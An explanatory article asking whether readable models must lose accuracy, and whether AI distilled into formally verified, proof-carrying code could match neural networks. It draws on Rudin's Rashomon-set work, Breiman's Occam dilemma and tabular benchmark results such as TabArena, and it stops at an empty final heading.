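# Do interpretable models lose accuracy, and could AI distilled into verified code compete?

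## What is claimed about turning neural networks into verified code?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the training examples. Developers have used this method to build translators, image generators and chatbots that outperform anything people know how to program directly. But developers mostly cannot explain how these systems work, which makes it hard to guarantee that a system will never do a particular harmful thing.

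One response is to use neural networks for learning but not deploy them. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research proposed that AI should discover algorithms and knowledge, and that people should then run these only as code with a mathematical proof of safety. They expected switching from networks to code to reduce performance little or not at all.

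Researchers in a separate line of work, most notably the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, argue that models people can read need not predict less accurately than models they can't. Whether this supports the proposal depends on what each side claims and on a few terms that are easy to confuse.

### Terms, with small examples

A *black box* is a model whose computation people cannot follow. A large language model is the usual example. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also applies the term to formulas that a company keeps secret, but secrecy matters little here because publishing the weights of a large network would not make it easier to follow.

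An *inherently interpretable model* is one whose structure a person can follow without a separate method to explain it. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm found these rules in data from Florida, but a judge could apply them by hand.

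The remaining terms all fit one toy problem, adding two binary numbers.

A *specification* is a precise formal statement of what a program must or must not do. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, give one for binary addition. Each input must be a list of zeros and ones. The output must be another such list, and it must satisfy

value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b),

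where "value" turns a list of bits into the whole number it stands for. There is nothing here about carrying digits. Any method of adding will do, so long as the equation holds.

*Verified code* is code with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. Testing a program that adds two numbers on a million pairs could still miss a pair on which it fails, whereas a proof covers every pair. Bursuc and colleagues call it *vericoding* when an AI writes both the code and the proof from a specification that a person supplies.

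*Distillation into code* means turning what a trained network has learned into ordinary program source code. (AI developers more often use "distillation" for training a small network on a large one's outputs, which only produces another network.) In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) distilled the adder into code. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input step by step and keeps a running internal state, until it added without error. The weights of such a network typically look random, but when the researchers plotted its internal states, about ten thousand points fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits. One bit was the digit to write down and the other was the carry.

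Once the clusters were labelled, the network's behaviour could be written as a small table. An automated search looked for the shortest formulas that reproduced the table and put them into a Python program. The program in effect uses the schoolbook method: it adds the two digits and the carry, writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is two or more. In *Provably Safe AI*, a conference talk, Tegmark (2023) described how his team translated this kind of program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those that never occurred in training.

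### The 2023 proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro want to do for powerful AI what the adder experiment did for arithmetic. Their path has three steps:

1. Use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge.
2. Use AI to implement these as proof-carrying code.
3. Create a global industry standard for hardware and operating systems that run only code carrying a suitable proof.

*Proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s, is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. The machine that receives the program checks the proof before running it. This is workable because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding a proof means searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, while a complete checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. People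 would have to understand the specification and the checker, but they would not have to understand the program or its proof, or trust the AI that wrote them. Checking would not slow the machine down for long, since an operating system could record which proofs it had already checked.

Producing such code involves four jobs that people traditionally did themselves: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that machine learning is already better than people at discovery in many areas. They want people to control the specification, with AI helping to make sure that it leaves out nothing desirable. In 2023, they considered writing the code and writing the proof the two really hard jobs. As an example of what people had managed, they gave seL4, an operating system kernel that they say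 took a "gargantuan effort" to verify. AI has since taken over part of this work. When Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf language models formal specifications in 2025, the models produced working code with a valid proof for 82% of those in Dafny and 27% of those in Lean, a language more common among mathematicians.

The hardware standard is meant to stop anyone from skipping the rest. Chips would not run a program that lacked a proof appropriate to its risk, and the authors would begin with nuclear weapons, biohazard laboratories and the processors that run advanced AI. In the finished scheme, all deployed artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would consist of proof-carrying code. They say this code will "generally not" consist of neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. They call this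 claim controversial.

There are two routes from a network to code. On the direct route, an AI writes the program itself. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the AI to a physicist, whose brain is as opaque as any network but who can still write down how objects move under gravity, which someone else can then turn into software. They caution that humans are the only species that does this at all well, so an AI may need roughly human-level intelligence before it can convert everything it knows into code. Some researchers fear that this would be too late.

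In the other approach, an AI extracts the algorithm from another network's weights. This is an automated form of *mechanistic interpretability*, the reverse engineering of the computation inside a trained network. The adder was produced this way. *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* (Mayer, 2023), a commentary on one of Tegmark's talks, divides the work between an "AI learner" and an "AI neuroscientist". In his 2023 talk, Tegmark suggested trying extraction if no AI is yet capable enough to write the desired tool outright.

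His emphasis seems to have shifted since. In *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk with the same title, Tegmark (2025) refers to networks that learn and then vericode. In the abstract of *Neural network interpretability*, Tegmark (2026) looks ahead to AI systems that "self-export" what they have learned into formally verified code.

### Why the authors expect no loss of performance

Their argument starts with why neural networks are much better at *finding* algorithms than a brute search through programs. A network's output changes smoothly as its weights change, so a training procedure can calculate which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and improve the network step by step. Ordinary programs don't change smoothly in this way. A brute search for the best Python program for a task would have to go through an exponentially large set of separate candidates.

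This advantage, however, applies only during training. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "The black box helps for learning, not for execution." A finished network is just one way of organising a massively parallel computation, and they hold that traditional software offers others that can be similarly efficient. If verified software replaces a network and replicates its functionality, they write, "we shouldn't expect to suffer a performance hit". They add that the code may even be more efficient, since networks do worse than older, hand-designed methods on some basic tasks, such as interpolation in few dimensions (estimating values between known data points when only a few variables are involved).

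The argument assumes software that already does what the network did, and concludes that running it this way should bring no penalty. The efficiency of parallel hardware doesn't settle whether anyone can write that software. Tegmark's later remarks leave open the possibility that code would capture only part of what a network knows. In the 2025 talk he told his audience that they could code up only "a modest fraction" of what they know, and conjectured that for neural networks the fraction grows with intelligence.

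*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that distilling an AI into verified code is also "a form of capability reduction", as long as the AI can write down only part of its knowledge. It gives the example of a physicist who can program a rocket's steering but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother.

### Rudin's claim and the chain that would link the two

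Rudin, who writes about prediction in settings such as courts and hospitals, calls it a myth that there is necessarily an *accuracy–interpretability tradeoff*. Many people in machine learning assume this tradeoff, in which making a model easier to understand makes it predict worse. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) find "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff", at least over the whole process of working with data, in which analysts who can read a model also notice and fix its mistakes.

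The claim is strongest for *tabular data*, where each column already has a meaning, such as age or number of past strokes. In an image, a single pixel means very little by itself. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on images, and the interpretable models they recommend for them are also neural networks, designed so that a person can follow some of the intermediate steps.

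Together with Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, this suggests an argument that readable models lose little or no accuracy, that code is readable, and that replacing a network with code should therefore lose little or no accuracy.

Rudin and her colleagues assert the premise about accuracy, but they do not extend it to verified software. The ten challenges in their survey range from sparse decision trees to interpretable reinforcement learning and do not include formal proof. Tegmark and Omohundro assert something close to the conclusion, but they base it on the argument about learning and execution and cite nothing by Rudin. The intermediate step, that code is readable, is harder to attribute to anyone. Tegmark anticipates that both the code and the proof will be too long for people to read, and answers that only the proof's validity needs checking. The whole chain is therefore an inference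 that a reader might make from the two literatures, and it would be wrong to credit either group with it.

Two of the proposal's own supporters, Tegmark and Omohundro, also concede a possible limit in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which they wrote with a larger group. A safety proof has to rely on a "world model", a description of the AI's surroundings. Where that model must cover human behaviour, the paper accepts that there may be a "fundamental trade-off between interpretability and predictive accuracy". It suggests letting the model allow for a range of things a person might do, without predicting which. This keeps the model readable but makes its forecasts less specific.

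### Readable, written as code, and proved

The chain also conflates three properties that a system can have separately: a person can read it, a programmer can express it as conventional code, and someone can prove that it meets a specification.

Take a *generalized additive model* (GAM), which adds up one separate curve per input. A hospital might use one to score a patient's risk:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(temperature) + …

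A doctor can look at a plot of each curve and see how a patient's age affects the score. A programmer can store every curve as a table and write the sum in a few lines. The model is therefore readable, conventional code, but nobody has proved anything about it. To prove something, somebody would first have to specify a property the code must satisfy, such as "the score never falls as age rises", which a computer could confirm from the age table. Reasoning about the program alone can't establish that the score is right about the next patient, because that also depends on the patient.

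An interpretable image network is partly readable without being conventional code. Every neural network is already code in a trivial sense, since a short program can compute its output from a file of billions of weights. But this doesn't make the network easier to understand, and it is not what Tegmark and Omohundro mean by traditional software. A proof does not strictly require readability either. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows for a guarantee about an uninterpretable system if a verifier can establish that the system or its output meets the specification. It lists replacing networks with verifiable software as a complementary approach.

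A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so a wrong program can be verified if the specification is too weak. If the specification for binary addition required only a list of zeros and ones, for example, a program that always answered "0" would pass. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their own collection that a trivial solution could satisfy.

### What the chain leaves open

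If the evidence for the premise about accuracy comes mainly from tables with meaningful columns, does the premise also hold for images and language, where neural networks have made their largest gains? Where the best readable model is itself a network, does its readability make it easier to turn into a program? How much of what a large network has learned can be written as explicit rules, like steering a rocket, and how much is hard to write that way, like recognising one's mother? Could a fixed program act well in open-ended situations that nobody listed in advance?

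In the blog post *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Bayesian Investor finds the strategy plausible but asks how developers could train a new network on hardware that runs only provably safe software, since training means running the network before any proof about it exists. The resources needed to produce the proofs, and specifications good enough to be worth proving, are also uncertain. If verified code turned out slower to build or less capable than the best network, developers would face what safety researchers call an *alignment tax*, and they might not accept it while competitors kept deploying networks.

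## Why might a simple model predict as well as a complex one?

The tradeoff that Rudin calls a myth has a respectable origin in the work of the statistician Leo Breiman, who helped invent the random forest and CART, a standard method for growing decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest grows perhaps a hundred trees, with some randomness in how each one grows, and predicts by taking a vote among them.

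Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, compared single decision trees with random forests on ten data sets, and the forest had a lower error rate on all of them. The tree misclassified 12.4% of letters of the alphabet and the forest 3.4%. For handwritten digits, the tree's error rate was 17.1% and the forest's 6.2%. On diabetes data the forest hardly helped, lowering the error rate from 25.3% to 24.2%. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma and wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors."

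DARPA, the research agency of the US military, also included a chart of the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability in a call for research on explainable AI. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, pointed out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She doubted that anyone could draw a fair one, because it would make little sense to compare CART, which dates from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and attribute the difference to interpretability. She also objected to comparing algorithms on a fixed data set, because in her experience correcting the mistakes that an interpretable model exposes often helps more than changing the algorithm.

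Rudin (2025) replies to Breiman in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. She thinks he saw a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability partly because the simple models he used, linear models and CART trees, were too simple or badly fitted.

### Readable models that can bend

The first section introduced the generalized additive model (GAM) as a sum of curves. In full, it is

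g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

E[y] is the average outcome for cases with inputs x₁ to xₚ, β₀ is the constant, and each f is the curve for one input. The *link function* g converts the average to a scale on which the terms can sensibly be added. For a yes-or-no outcome, the average is a probability p, and the usual link is log(p/(1 − p)), which lets the sum be any number while p stays between 0 and 1. A patient whose terms add up to −2 has a risk of about 12%. If their age curve contributed one unit more, the risk would be about 27%.

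A linear model is the special case in which every f is a straight line, which severely restricts what it can fit. In Rudin's example, the risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off. A straight line can't fit that shape but a GAM can, and its curve for age still fits on a single plot. A plain GAM can't express an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on another.

Decision trees consist of little else but interactions, since each question applies only to the cases that earlier answers sent its way. A *sparse* tree is one with few leaves, the end points where it makes a prediction. One way to get a tree that is both sparse and accurate is to look for the tree that minimises

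(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves).

The number λ is the penalty for each leaf in the tree. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases.

The third common type is the *risk score*, which doctors often use. It gives a few points for each of a few facts and adds them up:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ,

where each x is 1 if the fact holds and 0 if not, and each b is a small whole number, usually zero. A short table or formula then converts the score into a probability. A person can do the sum in their head, but finding the best points is hard. With ten facts and between −5 and 5 points for each, there are already about 26 billion possible scores. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary regression is quick, but a coefficient of 0.4 becomes 0 and its information disappears.

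### Growing a tree and optimising one

CART avoids a hard search by building the tree greedily. It picks the question that best separates the cases at that step, splits them, and repeats this on each part without reconsidering earlier choices. It then prunes branches that don't help much.

A made-up example shows how a greedy method can go wrong. Suppose an alarm should sound when exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. A faulty warning light matches the right answer 60% of the time. Checking either valve alone leaves the chance that the alarm should sound at 50%, so a greedy method checks the light first. Checking one valve next still adds nothing, so a tree limited to two checks in a row stays at 60% accuracy. The best tree of that size checks one valve and then the other, without using the light, and is always right.

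Rudin argues that Breiman mistook CART's performance for that of decision trees in general. She excuses him because the computers of 1984 could not do a proper search. Newer algorithms find accurate sparse trees in seconds or minutes, even on large data sets.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. In 2018 FICO released data for a competition to explain black boxes. The task is to predict from 23 features of a credit history whether someone will default on a loan. According to the paper, the organisers thought no accurate interpretable model existed.

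| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Neural network with 8 layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the last) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model (readable) | 73.8% |
| Optimised tree with 7 leaves (readable) | about 72% |
| Sparse GAM with 11 features (readable) | 72.3% |

The results of the first five models varied by roughly two or three percentage points from one test sample to another, so their order means little. The seven-leaf tree took 8.1 seconds to find and the sparse GAM took about three. Their similar predictive performance is striking because the GAM has no interactions, while the tree relies on them.

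### When many models are nearly as good as the best

The models in the table also rely on different variables to predict well. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled a summary risk rating in the data, the boosted trees' loss rose by 18% and the logistic regression's by only 2%. Scrambling a measure of how much of their available credit people were using raised the logistic regression's loss by 23% and did not change the additive risk model's loss.

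Breiman himself had noticed that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30 for a linear regression. Many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error, but they differ in which variables appear to matter. Breiman used this to criticize statisticians who treated a single fitted equation as the truth about nature. Rudin thinks it also removes Breiman's Occam dilemma.

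The argument needs a definition. The *Rashomon set* of a class of models F, with margin θ, is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }.

L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, and f̂ is the model in F with the lowest loss. For yes-or-no predictions, the loss can be the error rate. If the best tree is wrong 27% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that is wrong at most 28% of the time. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of models in F that belong to the set.

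Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove that under certain conditions a large set of models that predict nearly as well as the best one must contain simple models.

1. Take a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it, such as all linear models and the risk scores among them.
2. Suppose that every good complex model has a simple neighbour within a distance δ, where distance measures how much the outputs of two models differ.
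3. Suppose also that the loss is smooth, so that two models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most K × δ, for some constant K.
4. Then any complex model that beats the threshold of the Rashomon set by at least K × δ has a simple neighbour that meets the threshold too.

The larger the set, the more balls of radius δ fit inside it without overlapping. Each ball contains a simple model of its own, so there are at least as many good simple models as there are balls.

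The argument depends mostly on the second step. If simple models lie that close to every good complex one, and K × δ is no more than θ, then the best complex model has a good simple model near it, however small the set of good models is. The size of the set matters more when simple models are scattered unevenly, because a larger set is then more likely to include a simple one.

The paper illustrates this with an artificial case in which the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If 1% of all complex models are good, the chance that 500 randomly chosen models are all bad is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. For a class of 100,000 models, and allowing for luck in the data, the paper calculates that 526 simple models are enough for 99% confidence. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156.

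Real ratios are far below 1%. Semenova and colleagues estimated them for 38 public data sets, using decision trees up to seven questions deep, and the ratios they class as large are around 10⁻³⁷ percent. At that rate, a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ simple models to be likely to include a good one. The set of good models can still be enormous, because there are so many possible trees, but chance can't explain why simple models succeed. They have to lie systematically close to the good complex ones. The paper acknowledges that this kind of condition isn't easy to check for most methods and data sets.

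The experiments do support a weaker, more practical claim. In every case where the ratio was large, five algorithms of very different complexity scored within about five percentage points of each other. The algorithms sometimes agreed when the ratio was small, too. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues pass on a rule of thumb from this work: if several different algorithms score about the same, a simple model that does as well may exist and is worth looking for.

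These experiments also used a generous margin θ of five points. All the models in the FICO table lie within about four points of each other, so a model could be worse than every one of them and still count as nearly as good as the best. Whether five points is a small loss depends on what the model is used for.

### What noise does

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that so many models are almost equally good largely because of *noise*, meaning randomness in the outcome that the inputs don't determine. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime may depend on whether they happen to find a job.

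The effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that chance flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability ρ. A prediction that was right becomes wrong when the outcome flips, and one that was wrong becomes right. So the new error rate is

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × (old error rate).

If a complex model is wrong 10% of the time and a simple one 14%, a margin θ of two points leaves the simple model outside the Rashomon set. When ρ is 30%, the error rates become 34% and 35.6%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 1.6, so the simple model is inside the set. The gap is also harder to detect. With 1,000 test cases, the sampling error of each rate grows from about 0.9 points to about 1.5, which is nearly the size of the gap.

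The 2023 paper traces how noise can lead an analyst to a simpler model. Noise makes the loss more variable, which makes it easier to *overfit*, or learn accidents of the training data that don't recur in new data. When the model does worse on cases held back from training, the analyst switches to a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class is good, so an even simpler model may do just as well.

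Semenova and colleagues have some evidence for each step. They prove the first step for several kinds of noise. When they added noise to four real data sets, the best depth for a CART tree decreased. Across 19 data sets, the share of good models was larger in simpler classes. In a further test on 12 data sets, they flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes, and the number of good trees up to four questions deep rose on average.

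They also say that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. The two papers don't combine into a single proof, because the 2019 theorem assumes a smooth loss, while most of the noise results use the error rate, which jumps whenever a single prediction changes.

The argument also depends on the source of the noise. If the outcomes themselves are random, the complex model offers no further gain in accuracy. But if a clerk recorded some outcomes wrongly, the bad records only hide the difference between the models, because the simple model in the example is still wrong about 14% of real cases and the complex one about 10%.

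The amount of data also matters, because more data weakens the pressure towards simpler models. In the paper's bound on overfitting, the term that increases with noise falls with the square root of the number of training examples, so a hundred times as much data makes that term about a tenth as large.

### Credit, manholes and rearrest

Bruce Hoadley of Fair, Isaac (now FICO) described one of the earliest practical cases in a comment published alongside Breiman's paper. He wanted to predict which credit card customers would fall seriously behind on their payments. He fitted scorecards, which are GAMs whose curves are flat steps, with 27 to 36 customer characteristics, and all did equally well on the test data. He kept the smallest and tried adding interactions, but none improved it. The scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built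 earlier on the same data.

The scorecard had 162 weights, and Hoadley called it the Fat Scorecard because a typical one used about 15 characteristics. It beat a thinner, more traditional scorecard on the original test data and again on data from one, two and three years later. So some extra complexity improved predictions, but the improvement stopped well short of the complexity of a neural network. The final formula could also be simple partly because people had already processed the raw data. In a simplified account of the company's method, Hoadley describes how engineers turned 24 monthly bills and payments into hundreds of meaningful characteristics, such as how often a customer had recently been more than two months late.

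Hoadley did not claim that this would work on every data set. Breiman answered that the company's method was "an exception", and that in credit rating interpretability is a secondary goal "that can be finessed". He gave the example of a money manager who picked stocks with large neural networks and kept clients happy by showing them simple trees fitted to the networks' outputs. Rudin replies that Hoadley's result was the norm.

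She came to favor simple models through her work, starting in 2007, on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. When the data was held constant, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The improvement came from showing the simple models to power engineers, whose comments exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about it. This is good evidence that readability can raise accuracy in practice, but weaker evidence about what a complex model could have achieved on the corrected data.

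The third case is criminal recidivism. US courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS considers more than 130 factors, while the three-rule list quoted in the first section uses only age, sex and prior offences. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives on data from Broward County, Florida.

Beating COMPAS doesn't show that simple rules can match a powerful learned model. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin herself says that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if published. Her more relevant statement is that standard machine learning methods and interpretable models are about equally accurate at predicting recidivism, under many definitions of recidivism.

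### Where the theory stops

All three cases are forecasts about people or equipment from incomplete records, where nobody expects to be right nearly every time. Rudin's 2025 paper treats this uncertainty as a condition for simple models to predict as well as complex ones. It distinguishes noisy problems, where the outcome is still random once the inputs are known, from non-noisy ones, where the inputs determine the answer. For example, an image of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin counts computer vision and language as non-noisy, and says that "unimaginably complex neural network models" dominate them. She writes that such networks "haven't made a dent" in noisy problems, and she believes that they can't.

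Breiman's own results fit this division fairly well, with a real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on some of his datasets and almost none on the rest. The random forest's advantage was large on letters and digits, where a correct answer exists and a person can usually see it, but only about one point on diabetes.

Both of the theory's assumptions fail for images. There is little noise to shrink the gap between a good model and a slightly worse one. A short tree or a sum of curves over individual pixels is also not close to any good image classifier, so the theory can't assume that a good model has a simple one near it. Semenova and colleagues warn that even the trees they used to measure Rashomon sets may be unsuitable for images. Accurate, readable image models may still be possible, but this theory gives no reason to expect them.

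Whether language is "not noisy" depends on the task. The label fits identifying which language a sentence is written in, but not predicting the next word or piece of a word, which is how developers first train large language models. The next word is almost certain after "The capital of France is", but thousands of words could follow "She opened the door and saw", and the text so far doesn't determine which one the author chose. By Rudin's definition, next-word prediction is a noisy problem, but complex networks dominate it.

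So noise is not enough to make simple models competitive. Language models train on vast amounts of data, which makes overfitting less of a reason to prefer a simple model. Small losses also add up over a passage, unlike in a single yes-or-no forecast. If a simpler model gave each correct word a probability 2% lower in relative terms, it would give a 500-word passage a probability about 25,000 times lower. Above all, a simple class of models would have to come close to the good complex ones, and Rudin's paper doesn't name such a class for language.

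Noise can also depend on which variables were measured, since Breiman described it as the effect of unmeasured ones. A loan default is hard to predict from 23 columns, but it may be less random given the applicant's full bank records and correspondence. A network that can use those documents might beat a scorecard that can't, even if the two predict equally well from the 23 columns. The FICO result shows only that a complex model added little given those columns, and Rudin's view that networks can't make progress on noisy problems needs the same qualification.

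A problem without noise can also have a simple solution. Binary addition has no noise, yet the small network in the first section learned a method that fits in a few lines of Python. This was possible because addition follows a short, exact rule. Rashomon theory is about approximate models that are good enough, and it can't be used to tell which other neural network skills follow such a rule.

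## What do benchmarks on tabular data show?

Rashomon theory gives conditions under which a readable model can match a black box. To find out how often this happens in practice, researchers run many methods on many data sets and compare their errors.

According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand showed in the 2000s that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of far more complex ones on a widely used collection of data sets. But such a figure can hide a large difference in error rates. Suppose guessing is wrong 50% of the time and the best model is wrong 2% of the time. A simple model that achieves 90% of that improvement is still wrong 6.8% of the time, more than three times as often as the best model.

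### Modern GAMs against common black boxes

The *Explainable Boosting Machine* (EBM) does best among readable models in most recent comparisons. It is a GAM that may include a few pairwise terms, each of which depends on two inputs.

The training procedure takes the inputs one at a time. For each input, it fits a tiny tree to the remaining error using only that input, then adds a small fraction of the tree's prediction to the score. After many rounds, the trees for each input add up to a single curve made of small steps. A pairwise term depends on two inputs, so a person can read it as a heat map instead of a curve.

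Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned every model extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and judged how easily a person could read the GAMs' plots. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data. An earlier study of five GAMs and six common models on twelve data sets had reached a similar result. Its summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls modern GAMs "technically equivalent" to black boxes.

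The number of runs makes this evidence look larger than it is. The runs average about 245 for each pair of model and data set, but the sample that matters is the 20 data sets, because repeating runs on the same data reveals little about other data. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. A strict tradeoff would mean that the readable model always loses, so a GAM that ties on some data sets and loses on others is enough to refute it. This is good evidence against the view that only black boxes can be accurate, but it doesn't show how much less accurate a GAM is on average.

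In a much larger study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets, with more than 700,000 training runs. They included no random forest, boosted trees or ordinary neural network, so their results rank interpretable methods against each other but can't measure how much accuracy they lose compared with other models.

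The ranking can still help someone choose a readable model. On the 137 regression data sets, where the task is to predict a number, EBMs and *symbolic regression* did best. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data, much like the search that turned the adder network into Python. On the 79 classification data sets, where the task is to predict one of two categories, the methods' results overlapped heavily and had no stable order. Billa and colleagues also found that methods that explicitly look for small, sparse models take much longer to train, an "interpretability tax" separate from lost accuracy.

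### A harder test

TabArena is a public benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built it by reviewing 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks by hand and keeping 51. They wanted real prediction tasks with between 500 and 250,000 training rows, and excluded duplicates, data with leaks, and tables made from images.

They also tried to get the best out of every method. For most methods, they tested the default settings and 200 random alternatives, then scored the default, the best single setting ("tuned") and a weighted combination of several settings ("ensembled"). The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search. Even the tuned entries average eight copies of a model, each trained on a slightly different part of the data. This needn't make an EBM less readable, because if the scores are averaged before being converted into probabilities,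 the average of several sums of curves is another sum of curves.

The EBM's main rivals are of two kinds. *Boosted trees* also add many small trees together, but each tree can combine many inputs, so the sum no longer splits into readable curves. LightGBM is a popular version. The newer rivals are *pretrained tabular models*, which began with a network called TabPFN. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, describe how they trained a model of this kind:

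1. A program invents a random network of causes and effects, generates a table from it, and picks one column as the outcome.
2. The neural network reads the table with some of the outcomes hidden and predicts them. The training procedure adjusts its weights to reduce the error.
3. This repeats with new tables. The first stage of training alone has 500,000 steps with 64 tables each, or 32 million tables.
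4. To use the finished network on real data, an analyst gives it all the rows with known outcomes together with the new rows. It predicts the missing outcomes without any further change to its weights.

TabAbax is tiny compared with a large language model, but its weights, about 29 million of them, are far too many for a person to read. It also has no fixed formula for a given table, because each prediction depends on all the rows the model was given.

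### Reading the scores

TabArena ranks methods by *Elo*, the rating system used in chess. A method wins against another on a data set if its error is lower, and the ratings are fitted so that

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)),

where the gap is the method's rating minus its opponent's. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition. If one method is 147 points ahead of another, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.37)), so it should win on about 70% of data sets. A 400-point lead corresponds to 91%.

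Elo ignores the size of each win. To measure size, Erickson and colleagues introduced *improvability*:

improvability = (method's error − best method's error) / method's error,

averaged over the data sets. If a method has an error of 0.20 and the best method on that data set has 0.15, its improvability there is 25%. A method that came first on every data set would score zero.

The table compares the original results from June 2025 with the leaderboard of October 2026, which Cheng and colleagues reprint.

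| Method | Elo, 2025 | Improvability, 2025 | Elo, 2026 | Improvability, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, default | 1,000 | 21.0% | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,150 | 15.9% | 1,138 | 23.4% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,236 | 15.0% | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,450 | 9.0% | 1,368 | 17.7% |
| RealMLP (neural network), ensembled | 1,569 | 6.4% | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | not in the field | not in the field | 1,957 | 4.4% |

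The ratings from the two years are not directly comparable, so comparisons within one year are safer. Elo gives each method a single number fitted to its results against all opponents, so the number can change when the opponents do. The field grew from 16 models in 2025 to 99 entries in 2026, counting different settings of the same model separately. LightGBM's lower rating therefore doesn't mean that it got worse. Improvability also depends on the field, because it rises for the existing methods when a better one is added.

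In 2026, tuned LightGBM was 147 points ahead of the tuned EBM, so it should win on about 70% of data sets. Kumo-Tabular was 737 points ahead, which corresponds to nearly 99%. The improvability figures allow a rough estimate of the size of these wins. The best method's error averaged 78.8% of the EBM's, 82.3% of LightGBM's and 95.6% of Kumo-Tabular's. Dividing the first number by the other two suggests that LightGBM's error was about 4% lower than the EBM's and Kumo-Tabular's about 18% lower. (This is only approximate, because ratios of averages can differ from averages of ratios.)

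So EBMs are modestly less accurate than boosted trees, and the gap between EBMs and pretrained models is much larger. Boosted trees trail pretrained models by most of that larger gap. Kumo-Tabular would be expected to beat tuned LightGBM on about 97% of data sets.

The tuned EBM also did better than the tuned random forest in both years. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction in 2001, and a readable model now predicts slightly better than they do on this kind of data. Black boxes have also improved a great deal since then.

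In the 2025 results, the tuned EBM took a median of 0.02 seconds to make 1,000 predictions, compared with 0.33 seconds for tuned LightGBM and 10.26 seconds for the ensembled RealMLP, all on ordinary processors. This fits Tegmark and Omohundro's view that conventional software can run at least as efficiently as a neural network. However, the EBM lacks some of the knowledge that the more accurate models extract from the data.

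### Does the difference matter?

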